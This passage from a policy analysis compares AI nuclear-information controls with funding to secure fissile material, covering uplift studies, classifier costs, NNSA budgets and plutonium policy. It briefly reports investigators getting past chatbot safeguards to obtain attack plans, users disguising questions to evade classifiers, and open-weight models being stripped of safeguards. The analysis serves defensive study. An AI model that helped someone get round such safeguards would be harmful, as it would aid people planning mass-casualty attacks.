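| Reviewing false alarms | Close to zero | $0.3 million | Mostly automatic; 36,000 reviews by people |
| Total | $2.6 million | $26.3 million | |

The total cost for the five companies that the ATOMIC Act would probably cover is between $13 million and about $130 million a year. That range includes the $25 million used in the earlier examples and the $61.0 million that the Energy Department requested for International Nuclear Security, its programme for helping other countries protect their nuclear sites.

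The estimate leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing legitimate users. If a developer's controls blocked 1% of a million harmless nuclear conversations a year, and each block wasted ten minutes of someone's time at $50 an hour, that cost would be about $83,000 a year.

The five companies would need the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time nuclear experts, costing $5 million to $25 million. That is less than the $52.4 million requested for AI across NNSA's nonproliferation programmes, but the agency may not have that many suitable experts available. The companies would spend less if the same experts tested several companies' models and all five used the results of one large trial.

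The estimate depends most on how much traffic a separate classifier covers. Running it on every conversation instead of a tenth would add $45 million per developer, more than the entire high estimate. A developer could avoid most of that cost by adding nuclear misuse to a classifier it already runs, or by using a very cheap filter to send the larger classifier only the few conversations about nuclear topics.

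## How much nuclear terrorism risk do AI information controls remove?

AI information controls save s × u × L a year, so their value depends on the uplift (u) that unrestricted models would give terrorists and the share of that uplift (s) the controls prevent. No public source gives a figure for either. The evidence on uplift comes mainly from one large study of nuclear smuggling, a series of biology trials, and the judgement of people who have tested models or worked in nuclear security. The evidence on the share prevented is weaker because hardly any published safeguard tests involve nuclear questions.

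### What nuclear evaluations have found

The most relevant results, from NNSA's tests of Claude, are secret. In 2024 an NNSA official, Wendin Smith, told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could generate outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks, which explains why she wanted the tests but not what they found. NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for its classifier. The list suggests that the agency thought some conversations were worth catching, but it does not show that Claude gave better information than a library would provide.

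Developers' public documents provide little evidence of how much risk these controls remove. Anthropic included a section on radiological and nuclear risks in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but its later card for Mythos 5.1 has no such section. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern, but the paper does not list nuclear attacks. Testers may have omitted nuclear risks because they found little uplift, or because they cannot publish their findings.

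The largest public study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the research group Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of the 135 who worked on the nuclear scenario, 46 used an unreleased AI model from the start and 89 had only ordinary internet access. On a second day, 45 of the 89 revised their plans with the model's help. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed to it.

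The researchers found no "material uplift" in the nuclear scenario. They defined this as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Yet graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 26% of the AI-assisted nuclear plans. A model can evidently explain a subject well without making its users' plans much better than those of people with a search engine.

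However, the participants played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, who had to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and move it across a border. The study therefore tested whether AI raises M, the chance of obtaining material, and to some extent D, the chance of delivery. The participants did not plan how to build a bomb, so the study did not test K, the chance of making a working device. No published controlled study appears to have tested it.

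The result for M is also less reassuring than it looks. Plans were graded on their chance of success from 0 to 100%, so an improvement had to reach 10 percentage points to count as material. An increase in the average chance from 4% to 8% with AI would have doubled M without counting as material. The participants had taken at most two courses in nuclear science and worked for a few hours, whereas a group with a realistic chance would probably include trained people and take months.

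Gupta and colleagues also compared the AI-assisted plans with the historical record. Technical graders gave the plans an average 8% chance of delivering the material, and graders with backgrounds in terrorism or law enforcement gave them 14%. In a database of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, the authorities failed to recover the material in four cases (17%). The database would not include thefts that nobody noticed, and if there were four of those, the historical success rate would rise to 8 in 27, or 30%.

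### What biology trials suggest about practical work

Researchers have run many more trials in biology, and Gupta and colleagues list the results. In one 2026 trial, 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI models. In another, 153 novices did laboratory work. Those with AI did not do significantly better on the main outcome, although they had a modest advantage at intermediate stages. In Anthropic's small trial, which involved planning but no laboratory work, participants scored 1.7 times as high with one model and 2.5 times as high with another.

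The laboratory trial is probably the better guide to building a nuclear device, which also takes practical skill. It suggests that a large improvement on written tasks can shrink to a small one in hands-on work. But the trial had only 153 participants, far fewer than the roughly 1,200 needed to detect a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

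### Why uplift may be small

Nuclear weapons date from the 1940s, and much of the basic science is public. The VCDNP report says a group could possibly build a crude device from information already available. If so, an AI model would mainly save such a group time. Saving a few weeks of reading would change the chance of success very little for a group prepared to spend a year or more on the project.

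A group also needs skills that it cannot get by reading, such as the experience with explosives and machining that Bunn described. An AI model can explain and help plan a task, but it cannot provide that experience or keep the group's members loyal.

Terrorists' lack of fissile material, which some people cite as a reason that AI can hardly matter, lowers L and therefore the value of both kinds of protection, but it does not lower u.

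### Why it may be growing

AI models are getting better at replacing missing specialists. To test Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and its partner Frontier Design Group paired each of five PhD biologists with someone skilled in using AI, and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

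The same ability could let a terrorist group manage with fewer people. A physicist might get help with questions that would normally need an engineer, so the group would not have to recruit one. A smaller group has fewer members who might inform on it, which weakens one of Mueller's reasons for thinking nuclear terrorism very unlikely.

Poorly informed groups could gain even from simple answers. The Islamic State's buyers could have learned from almost any chatbot that red mercury does not exist. Controls would not prevent that kind of help, because developers have no good reason to block a correct answer about a well-known hoax.

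Still, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to create a novel biological or chemical weapon. Testers found tenfold errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model's answers also included assurances that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and its plans changed only when users challenged them. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of these errors.

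The groups that most need AI's help are therefore the least able to check it. A wrong answer stated confidently could waste their money or lead them to abandon a better approach, so AI could lower some groups' chance of success. In at least one of the four types of attack that Gupta and colleagues studied, AI had opposite effects on new plans and revised plans.

### Khlaaf's objection to the classifier

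Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's nuclear safeguards as "security theater". In the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper she co-wrote, claims more broadly that language models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. It treats as speculation the idea that they could make nuclear and other such weapons easier to acquire.

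Khlaaf is probably right that Claude has not learned many real secrets, since governments do not put them on the internet. But a model could still help a group by explaining public science, correcting the group's mistakes or combining facts from many sources. NNSA's warning signs apply to such conversations even if the answers contain nothing classified.

Two tests make it unsafe to rely on the claim that a model can provide only information from its training data. The crop disease in the Mythos exercise was hypothetical, so the model could not simply have repeated a published solution. In a programming test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could make a piece of code run 427 times as fast. The company estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. These results do not show that a model could work out secret weapons knowledge, which may depend on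 unpublished experiments.

Anthropic's case for the classifier is that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable, and that they can already take useful steps. This argument doesn't depend on Claude knowing any secrets now. The project's timetable supports starting early. More than a year passed between NNSA's first tests and the classifier's announcement, so a developer that waited for proof of danger might have a dangerous model in public use for that long before it had a classifier.

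That argument justifies building a cheap safeguard before it is needed, but it doesn't justify a higher estimate of the present benefit. If Khlaaf is right about today's models, the classifier prevents very little now and is mostly useful as preparation for later ones. NNSA is in the best position to judge, because it can compare Claude's answers with public and classified information. It could publish a general conclusion about how much the model adds without revealing the answers.

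### Help with getting material, and more groups trying

AI may be more useful for obtaining material than for building a device. In 2025, VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held two meetings and a series of consultations with AI developers and nuclear security experts. The participants generally thought that AI would help attackers most in choosing a nuclear facility and planning an attack on it. Much information about civilian facilities is public, but VCDNP describes it as too extensive and technical for most attackers to use without a machine's help. AI could also help attackers deceive staff, recruit insiders or carry out cyberattacks.

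Some of the experts doubted this was new, because older software can also search large collections of documents. Attackers would probably also still need to get inside the highest-risk sites. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, which is some evidence against a large effect on M, but their participants planned to acquire and smuggle material on a small budget, a different task from attacking a guarded facility.

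A classifier designed to detect signs of weapons development may miss questions about a facility's layout or staff, which can resemble those from a journalist, a local resident or an engineering student. Refusals and classifiers aimed at terrorism and hacking may catch some of these questions. Facilities can also publish less and strengthen their defences, which would work against attackers using any model.

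Besides making a bomb look easier to build, AI could increase A, the number of serious attempts each year, by helping extremists find recruits. Little is known about whether this is happening. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the threats "not well understood" in a letter asking GAO to examine how AI had changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism.

Even a few more attempts could noticeably raise the risk. Bunn's example has 0.6 attempts a year, so one extra attempt every 20 years would raise the attempt rate, A, by about 8%. The risk would probably rise by less than that, because a group that tries only because a chatbot encouraged it is likely to be less capable than average.

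### How much of the uplift do controls prevent?

Gupta and colleagues provide the best public evidence that controls can work. Their study found that Amazon's model gave material uplift for radiological attacks. Amazon then added examples of the problem to the model's safety training and updated its system for blocking harmful content. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the limits. A developer can therefore reduce the help its model gives non-experts, at least when it knows where the problem lies. The retest is weaker evidence that safeguards stop people who work hard to get around them.

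Other tests are less encouraging. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reported that investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained feasible plans for attacks, none of them nuclear or radiological. Protection also varies between developers. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet. A nuclear classifier might do better than these general safeguards because its subject is narrower. But a user blocked by one company can try another, so the least protected capable model may matter more than the average one.

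Open-weight models are the largest gap in AI information controls. VCDNP warns that malicious users can easily disable these models' safeguards, and it expects nuclear security staff, rather than AI developers, to do most of the work of countering AI-assisted attackers. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. A group able to obtain fissile material could probably also afford the computers to run an open-weight model, or pay a company that hosts one.

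The protection from this lag depends on how fast uplift is growing. If open-weight models were six months behind and uplift doubled every year, they would give about 71% as much uplift as the best closed models. Even perfect controls on the closed models could then prevent only the remaining 29% of the uplift for groups willing to switch. If uplift doubled every six months, the controls could prevent 50%. If uplift stopped growing because the models already explained everything useful in the public literature, open-weight models would catch up within six months, and the controls would then prevent none of the uplift for those groups.

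Some terrorist groups would not switch to a less restricted model. Some would use the most familiar chatbot or give up after a few refusals, and those who know little about AI may not realise there is an alternative. The groups most capable of building a bomb are probably also the most capable of finding another model, so controls may work best on the groups that pose the least danger.

### Benefits besides blocking answers

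A classifier can help identify a suspect even if it doesn't block every answer. Suppose it checks one in ten conversations and catches 95% of the dangerous ones it checks. A user who had 20 dangerous conversations would have an 86% chance of being flagged at least once. If the user disguised the questions well enough to cut the detection rate to 10%, that chance would fall to 18%. These figures assume that each conversation has an independent chance of being caught and that the user keeps the same account. A flag helps only if someone reviews it and alerts the police when the danger looks real.

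Reports of suspicious users from AI companies could be valuable because nuclear plots involve few people and leave few traces. They might give investigators the kind of lead that informers have provided in past smuggling cases. But the companies would have to report very few innocent people. If one user in ten million were a plotter and the system wrongly reported one innocent user in a million, about ten of every eleven reports would be false, even if the system caught every plotter.

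Nuclear evaluations can also show governments that uplift is rising. If a new model were much more helpful than earlier ones, officials would have several months to strengthen security at vulnerable sites before open-weight models caught up. This warning could be worth more than the tested developer's own safeguards because it would protect against attackers using any developer's model. But it has to come quickly, and the Technology Modernization Fund reports that limited computing infrastructure prevents NNSA from evaluating models rapidly.

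Controls may also slow states that want nuclear weapons. Unlike a terrorist group, a state can make its own HEU or plutonium, so technical knowledge matters more. NNSA and Anthropic set up their partnership to assess proliferation risks, including those from states. However, a state can employ its own scientists and run an open-weight model in its own laboratories, so restrictions on commercial chatbots would probably only delay it. Any benefit would add to the saving of s × u × L, which counts only terrorism.

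### Reasonable ranges for u and s

The values below are judgements, because no study measures either quantity directly. The values for K start from Bunn's 40%, so 60 of every 100 groups with material fail to make a working device. In the middle case, a lack of knowledge causes a fifth of those failures, or 12, and AI would turn a fifth of those 12 into successes. These 2.4 extra successes would raise K from 40% to 42.4%, a relative increase of 6%.

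| Effect of unrestricted AI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by lack of knowledge | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI would prevent | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Relative rise in K (making a device) | 0.75% | 6% | 30% |
| Relative rise in M (obtaining material) | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Relative rise in A (attempts per year) | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Combined uplift, u | About 1% | About 10% | About 50% |

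u is the rise in the whole risk, so it includes the effects on M and A as well as K. The table assumes no effect on delivery. The low case fits the view that AI mostly repeats what a capable group could find elsewhere. The middle case allows for a modest practical benefit, like the one in the laboratory trial, and some help with planning a theft. The high case requires AI to replace some missing specialists in practice as well as on paper. This is possible, but no public nuclear study has shown it.

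The share of uplift that controls prevent, s, is the product of three fractions: the fraction of groups that would first turn to a model with nuclear controls, the fraction of dangerous help those controls would block, and the fraction of blocked groups that would fail to find a substitute.

| Effect of AI information controls | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that first use a controlled model | 30% | 60% | 90% |
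| Dangerous help that the controls block | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Blocked groups that find no substitute | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of uplift prevented, s | About 1% | About 10% | About 50% |

Blocking is set at 90% even in the high case, below the 94.8% that Anthropic's classifier achieved on invented prompts, because real plotters would try to hide their purpose. The third row matters most because if every blocked group found an equally good open-weight model, s would be zero however accurate the classifier was. These values describe the main developers' controls as a whole, so an extra dollar spent on a company that already has good controls would buy only a small part of s.

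Controls would save 1% of L in the middle case, 0.01% if both u and s were low, and 25% if both were high. Controls prevent little of the help that any model can give, because open-weight models already provide it. If a new closed model suddenly gave much more help than the rest, both u and s would be higher until open-weight models caught up.

If K is far below 40%, different values of u are appropriate. If K were 1% and AI prevented failures at the same rate as in the middle case, almost 4 of every 99 groups that now fail would succeed, and K would rise to about 5%, an uplift of nearly 400%. But a group with a 1% chance of success probably has several serious problems, and better information would often solve only one of them.

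## Do the two compete for the same money, experts and attention?

A comparison per dollar is most useful to those who could spend the same money on either kind of protection, such as Congress and private foundations. An AI company could also fund either, but it has little reason to see guarding uranium as an alternative to restricting its models. Experts' time and politicians' attention are also limited, and more money doesn't quickly produce more of either.

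### The fiscal 2027 budget

NNSA's programmes for securing material share a budget account with Nuclear Threat Science, which leads the agency's work on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Congress decides each year how to divide that account. The Department of Energy's request for fiscal 2027 at first appears to show AI displacing material security.

| Programme | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
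|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | $328.0 million | $265.8 million | −19% |
| of which material removal | $37.7 million | $68.9 million | +83% |
| Global Material Security | $525.3 million | $390.6 million | −26% |
| of which International Nuclear Security | $86.0 million | $61.0 million | −29% |
| Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation | $498.3 million | $650.6 million | +31% |
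| of which Nuclear Threat Science | $148.0 million | $200.1 million | +35% |
| Whole account, including other programmes | $2,367.0 million | $2,389.6 million | +1% |

The counterterrorism programme would gain $152.2 million, of which about a third, $52.1 million, would go to Nuclear Threat Science. About $53 million would go to the emergency teams that search for nuclear devices and respond to accidents, $20 million to forensic work to trace nuclear material or an exploded bomb to its source, and $21.5 million to buildings, including classified rooms at a training centre in Albuquerque. Very little of the increase for Nuclear Threat Science can be for AI, because AI spending across NNSA's nonproliferation programmes would barely rise. AI testing therefore explains almost none of the $134.7 million cut to Global Material Security.

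The cuts would also affect work to prevent nuclear terrorism less than the percentages suggest. Material Management and Minimization would lose $62.2 million overall, but its plutonium work would lose $68.0 million, mainly because NNSA is moving a plutonium operation at Los Alamos into the weapons budget. Reactor conversion and material removal, the parts that keep HEU from terrorists abroad, would together gain $5.8 million. Within Global Material Security, nearly half the cut is to securing radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb. The cuts most relevant to an improvised nuclear device are $25.0 million from International Nuclear Security and $44.9 million from smuggling detection.

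In terms of the formula, the request moves money from reducing M, the chance of obtaining material, to reducing D, the chance of delivering and detonating a device. That could be a reasonable trade, because a 1% cut in either lowers the risk by the same amount. Forensics might also lower M by deterring governments from helping terrorists. But in Bunn's example values, gifts and sales by states account for only 5% of M, so even perfect deterrence would cut M by no more than that.

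### Does leftover money cover the cuts?

NNSA explains the cuts to Global Material Security by saying that Congress gave the programme more for 2026 than the administration had requested. Some of the extra money will pay for projects in 2027, and the department says the lower request is enough for "all planned priority work".

This is plausible for a single year, since the money doesn't expire when the fiscal year ends. But carrying money forward only spreads it out. If International Nuclear Security divided its 2026 and 2027 funding evenly, it would have $73.5 million a year, 13% less than the $84.7 million it had in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The 2025 figure included $20 million left over from earlier years.

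The department projects that International Nuclear Security will get $66.0 million in 2031, still 23% below its 2026 level. These projections are weak evidence of what the administration intends, because they appear to add a flat 2% a year to the 2027 request. But leftover money from 2026 cannot explain a lower budget in 2031.

NNSA also expects foreign partners to pay a larger share. If they do, sites could be just as well protected for less American money. The saving is less certain where a government is poor or doesn't think its material is at risk, which may be where American help matters most.

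### What Congress has done

The two armed services committees approved the request for the account in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Their bills authorise spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.08 billion for the account, about $305 million less than the administration wanted. It said the reductions were meant to reduce other countries' dependence on the United States and to focus Global Material Security on the work that matters most to national security. House Appropriations Committee Democrats, in *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies*, replied that the 12% cut from the 2026 level would make it harder to secure nuclear material at home and abroad. They were objecting to the House bill, which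 cuts much more than the administration proposed, so NNSA's point about leftover money does not address their objection.

In Washington, material security seems to be losing out to nuclear weapons more than to AI. The same House bill would give weapons programmes $1.7 billion more than in 2026, six times what it would cut from nonproliferation. The administration wanted to increase weapons funding by even more, $7.1 billion.

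The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on November 12. The government has been running on a stopgap law that was due to expire on December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and negotiators still had no deal four days before that deadline (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Stopgap laws usually hold programmes near the previous year's rate, so most of the changes in the table have probably not taken effect.

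Large sums labelled "AI" in the federal budget may also be for work other than testing whether chatbots could help terrorists. The administration proposed $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The office would use AI and supercomputers for scientific research, and the House committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill.

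### Who could do both jobs?

Money can be shifted between the two efforts more easily than experts can. The Department of Energy wants to "develop and retain experts" who can apply nuclear science to AI and evaluate new models quickly, which suggests it thinks it has too few.

Securing material requires a wider range of skills than restricting nuclear information in AI models. Someone who can judge a model's answer about a nuclear device may know little about alarm systems, guard training or customs work. The budget reflects this division. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear explosives, would receive 37% of the counterterrorism money in 2027 but only 13% of the money for International Nuclear Security. Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge would receive about a third of the International Nuclear Security money and 5% of the counterterrorism money.

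The two efforts probably overlap most in their need for experts who understand how usable a given material would be in a crude bomb. These experts can help decide which foreign sites are most urgent and also judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Even so, they may have enough time for both. Suppose a visit to a foreign site takes four specialists two weeks each, including preparation. Visiting the 11 sites with American HEU that officials had neglected for more than 20 years would then take less than two person-years. The five largest AI developers might need 10 to 50 full-time nuclear experts, so delaying some of the AI work by a few weeks could free enough time for all 11 visits.

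In practice, AI work may take experts' time away from securing fissile material. AI companies release new models every few months and want results before each release, whereas a visit to a foreign reactor can be postponed another year without anyone noticing. A manager with too few experts will be tempted to put the AI work first because it has a deadline.

The weapons programme competes for the same people on a much larger scale. NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told a House subcommittee that the agency faced "intense competition from the private sector" for talent and that 16.6% of its federal staff would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2026. That is some 330 of about 2,000 people. Most of them manage programmes and contractors, so the figure is weak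 evidence of how many laboratory scientists are about to leave.

An AI company that hires a weapons scientist to design better tests can make this shortage worse, because the government may lose someone who knew both the secrets and the foreign sites. The scientist also can't freely share classified knowledge with the company. Paying a laboratory for part of the scientist's time would usually be better for both the company and the government, if the laboratory uses some of the money to train a replacement.

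Training experts takes years. The Energy Department acknowledges that the United States no longer has a large group of laboratory staff with hands-on experience of producing nuclear weapons and fuel, because that production has declined since the Cold War. It has requested $174.4 million for 2027 for a programme that maintains these skills, nearly three times its request for International Nuclear Security. The skills programme serves many purposes, but it could do more to relieve the shortage than moving the same few experts between AI and material security.

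### Foundations

Private foundations can move money between the two more freely than anyone else. They don't need a separate budget line for each, and several of them fund work on both AI and nuclear weapons.

The MacArthur Foundation was for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work. Its last major nuclear programme aimed to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. The foundation's plan to leave the field became public in 2021, after an evaluation found no clear path to that goal. The decision followed from doubts about what its grants could achieve, so it is not an example of money moving from nuclear work to AI.

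No single funder has fully replaced MacArthur. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and Ploughshares continued to make nuclear grants. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which advise donors, set up newer funds that can support nuclear work. Both also direct money to AI safety, so for them a grant to study AI-assisted terrorism could come at the expense of one to secure HEU.

But these newer funders tend to care most about preventing a war between nuclear-armed states, which could kill far more people than a terrorist bomb. They may therefore choose a proposal on crisis communication between the US and China over one to remove HEU from a research reactor, before anyone compares the HEU proposal with AI controls.

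Private grants for nuclear policy have totalled tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide, far less than the $390.6 million requested for Global Material Security alone, so foundations cannot replace government programmes. They can pay for things that governments are slow or legally unable to fund, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative did with its $5 million at Vinča. They can also pay researchers and former officials to press governments to spend more, and a small grant may have the most effect there.

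### Could AI companies pay to secure material?

The money that AI companies spend on nuclear safeguards would hardly ever have gone to guarding uranium. If Anthropic had not built its nuclear classifier, its engineers would have worked on another safeguard or product, and no reactor would have stopped using highly enriched uranium any sooner. An adviser to the company should compare the classifier with other ways to reduce harm from its models. The classifier's cost matters to a government mainly if taxpayers pay part of it.

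If companies reimbursed the government for the experts' time, at the high estimate of $25 million a year for five developers, the payments would equal the proposed cut to International Nuclear Security. Congress would still have to choose to spend the savings on that program.

AI companies could also pay for material security directly. No major developer appears to have done so, and no one seems to have published a detailed proposal for it. The closest thing is probably the 2025 meetings that VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held between developers and nuclear security experts.

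Wealthy private donors have funded large nuclear projects before. In 2006, Warren Buffett pledged $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative towards an international reserve of low-enriched uranium, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. They did, and the IAEA now keeps the reserve in Kazakhstan. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, not to prevent theft, but it shows that a private gift can attract government money and create something an international agency runs.

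The sums needed for material security are small for a large company. Five AI developers giving $5 million each would match the $25.0 million cut. Google and Amazon also have a commercial interest in material security, because they have backed companies developing advanced reactors to power data centres. The Department of Energy warns that a single nuclear or radiological attack anywhere could significantly set back American nuclear power.

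Unlike a developer's own safeguards, a gift for material security would also protect against attackers using open-weight models or rival companies' products.

An AI company that donates money to secure fissile material might present the gift as a substitute for restricting its own model, although those restrictions may also protect against biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Governments might also hesitate to let a foreign technology company near their nuclear sites, particularly if it sells AI to the US military. Giving through the IAEA or a private group such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative would reduce that problem. NNSA already uses other governments' money for overseas security projects, but corporate money might need different legal arrangements.

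A company, like a government, could pay for transport casks, replacement fuel or training only in a country that had agreed to accept them.

### Political attention

The four Nuclear Security Summits gave national leaders a deadline for settling disputes over money, transport and replacement fuel. Russia did not attend the last one, in 2016, and no one has revived the series. The IAEA still holds nuclear security conferences, but mainly ministers and officials attend them.

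AI did not cause that loss of attention. The first international AI safety summit took place in Britain in November 2023, more than seven years after the last Nuclear Security Summit. More AI summits have followed, which could make it harder to get leaders to attend another set of meetings on nuclear material. But a government could also raise the subject at the AI summits, since some of the same leaders attend.

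Congress spends most of its time on nuclear issues other than AI testing and securing fissile material. The Congressional Research Service lists the main topics that members raised at five hearings on NNSA's 2027 budget. Members asked about producing plutonium cores for new warheads at all five, about Iran at three, and about the cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff at one. AI testing is not listed for any of them. These are summaries, so members may have mentioned it briefly, but it clearly did not crowd out questions about fissile material.

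The Senate Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for a briefing on the use of AI in designing and maintaining American weapons. The ATOMIC Act focuses more on the danger from terrorists and other adversaries. Its sponsors might persuade colleagues who follow technology, but not nuclear security, to spend time on nuclear terrorism. So far, interest in that danger has led to a proposal to test AI models, but none to restore the money for foreign nuclear sites.

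## Which policy decisions could change the risk more than either budget?

NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a removal target of 15 kilograms. The same document lists 19.7 metric tons of plutonium that the Department of Energy could give to American companies, about 1,300 times as much. Decisions in other countries can involve similar quantities. According to the National Academies, the world's civilian stocks of separated plutonium grew by 51 tons in ten years as a few countries kept reprocessing spent fuel. At that rate, these stocks grow by more every 18 months than the total amount of HEU and plutonium NNSA has removed since 1996.

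Tonnage is still a poor guide to risk, because losing track of one container could increase the risk far more than moving 20 tons between two well-guarded vaults.

### Surplus American plutonium

The United States planned to dilute many tons of plutonium left over from the Cold War and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop and instead process the plutonium into a form that companies could use to make fuel for advanced reactors. The order, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), exempts the department's legal obligations to South Carolina. Those obligations require the department to remove about 9.5 tons from the state, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025). But the department plans to dilute only the part of this plutonium that neither industry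 nor the weapons programme wants.

By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per device, 19.7 tons of plutonium is enough for about 2,460 bombs. The government argues for giving it to industry mainly on energy grounds. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) describes the plutonium as a multi-billion-dollar liability that could become a national asset, adding to domestic fuel supplies and attracting private investment. Five companies began negotiations in May 2026: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Any company chosen would pay to build, run and dismantle its own processing plant. It would also have to submit plans for transport, storage and security, and the department promises continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

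The plan could also improve security, because using plutonium in a reactor destroys some of it and makes the rest much harder to steal by mixing it with intensely radioactive waste. That benefit would disappear if a company later separated the plutonium again to recycle it.

Senator Edward Markey (2026) urged the president to cancel the plan, under which he said the government would make weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies for the first time. He argued that this would increase the risk of terrorists or hostile states getting the material. It would also undercut the U.S. policy, dating from the 1970s, of avoiding plutonium fuel at home and discouraging it abroad. Markey pointed out that during Trump's first term, the Energy Department abandoned an earlier plan to turn surplus plutonium into fuel because it would have cost $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for disposal.

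The $29 billion difference is not a good estimate of what taxpayers would lose now, because the companies would pay for the new plants. But it does suggest that the companies may struggle to make a profit. If one failed, the government might have to recover partly processed plutonium from a bankrupt start-up.

The fuel also has no obvious customers yet. No operating American reactor is built to use it, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power plant systems at New York University, told Kovac he was not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium properly.

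To estimate the effect on terrorism, the government could compare the sites and journeys each option would require. Disposal also involves processing plants and trucks, so only the risk the plan adds beyond disposal's should count. Suppose the companies opened five extra sites, and each raised the world's chance of a successful theft by 0.1%, after allowing for thieves who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. M, the chance that an attempt obtains material, would rise by 0.5%. That increase would cancel the benefit of removing HEU from the poorly guarded site in the earlier example, which accounted for 1% of the world's theft risk. The increase would cost about $15.5 million a year in Bunn's optimistic case and $585 million with his 2006 values.

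Mock attacks on the planned buildings and convoys could give a better estimate than the assumed 0.1%. The effect on other countries is harder to estimate and could be larger, since American sites would probably be better guarded than most. Only five of the 31 countries with nuclear power programmes have chosen to use plutonium fuel, according to the National Academies, and a sixth might find that choice easier to justify if the United States made it too.

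The president could reverse the decision alone, and Congress could refuse to fund the transfers. The government would then have to pay for disposal again. That cost is rising because the Energy Department is cancelling its main construction project for disposing of surplus plutonium and giving the equipment to the programme that makes plutonium cores for warheads. Opponents could also slow the plan through the courts. In September 2026, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project announced a formal demand for a public environmental review (*Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

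### HALEU for advanced reactors

Reactor conversion relies on the idea that uranium enriched to less than 20% cannot readily be used in a weapon. In June 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin and two colleagues challenged this in the journal *Science*. They argued that HALEU enriched to nearly 20% could be used in a bomb without further enrichment, although a bomb would need far more of it than of HEU. This mattered little while research reactors were the main users, because each holds a fairly small amount, but a single advanced power reactor could need tons. Kemp and his colleagues proposed a government security review and suggested either limiting enrichment to about 10% to 12% or protecting more highly enriched HALEU as if it were weapons-usable.

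One argument for keeping the 20% enrichment limit is that a thief would have to take hundreds of kilograms of fuel without being stopped, and a group able to do that might find it easier to steal a smaller quantity of HEU. A lower limit could also force companies to redesign reactors, enlarge their cores or refuel them more often. It might also make governments less willing to convert research reactors, although replacing a few kilograms of HEU with HALEU would still be a clear improvement.

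The two sides disagree most about whether a terrorist group, as opposed to a state, could make a working device from HALEU. Only weapons scientists with access to classified information can settle that. A state could also enrich HALEU further into HEU, since most of the enrichment work is already done. The dispute may therefore matter more for the spread of weapons to states than for terrorism.

American security rules distinguished HALEU from ordinary reactor fuel before the *Science* article was published. NRC regulations place a site with at least 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in material enriched to between 10% and 20% in the middle of three security categories. The site needs more protection than one with ordinary fuel but less than one with enough HEU for a bomb.

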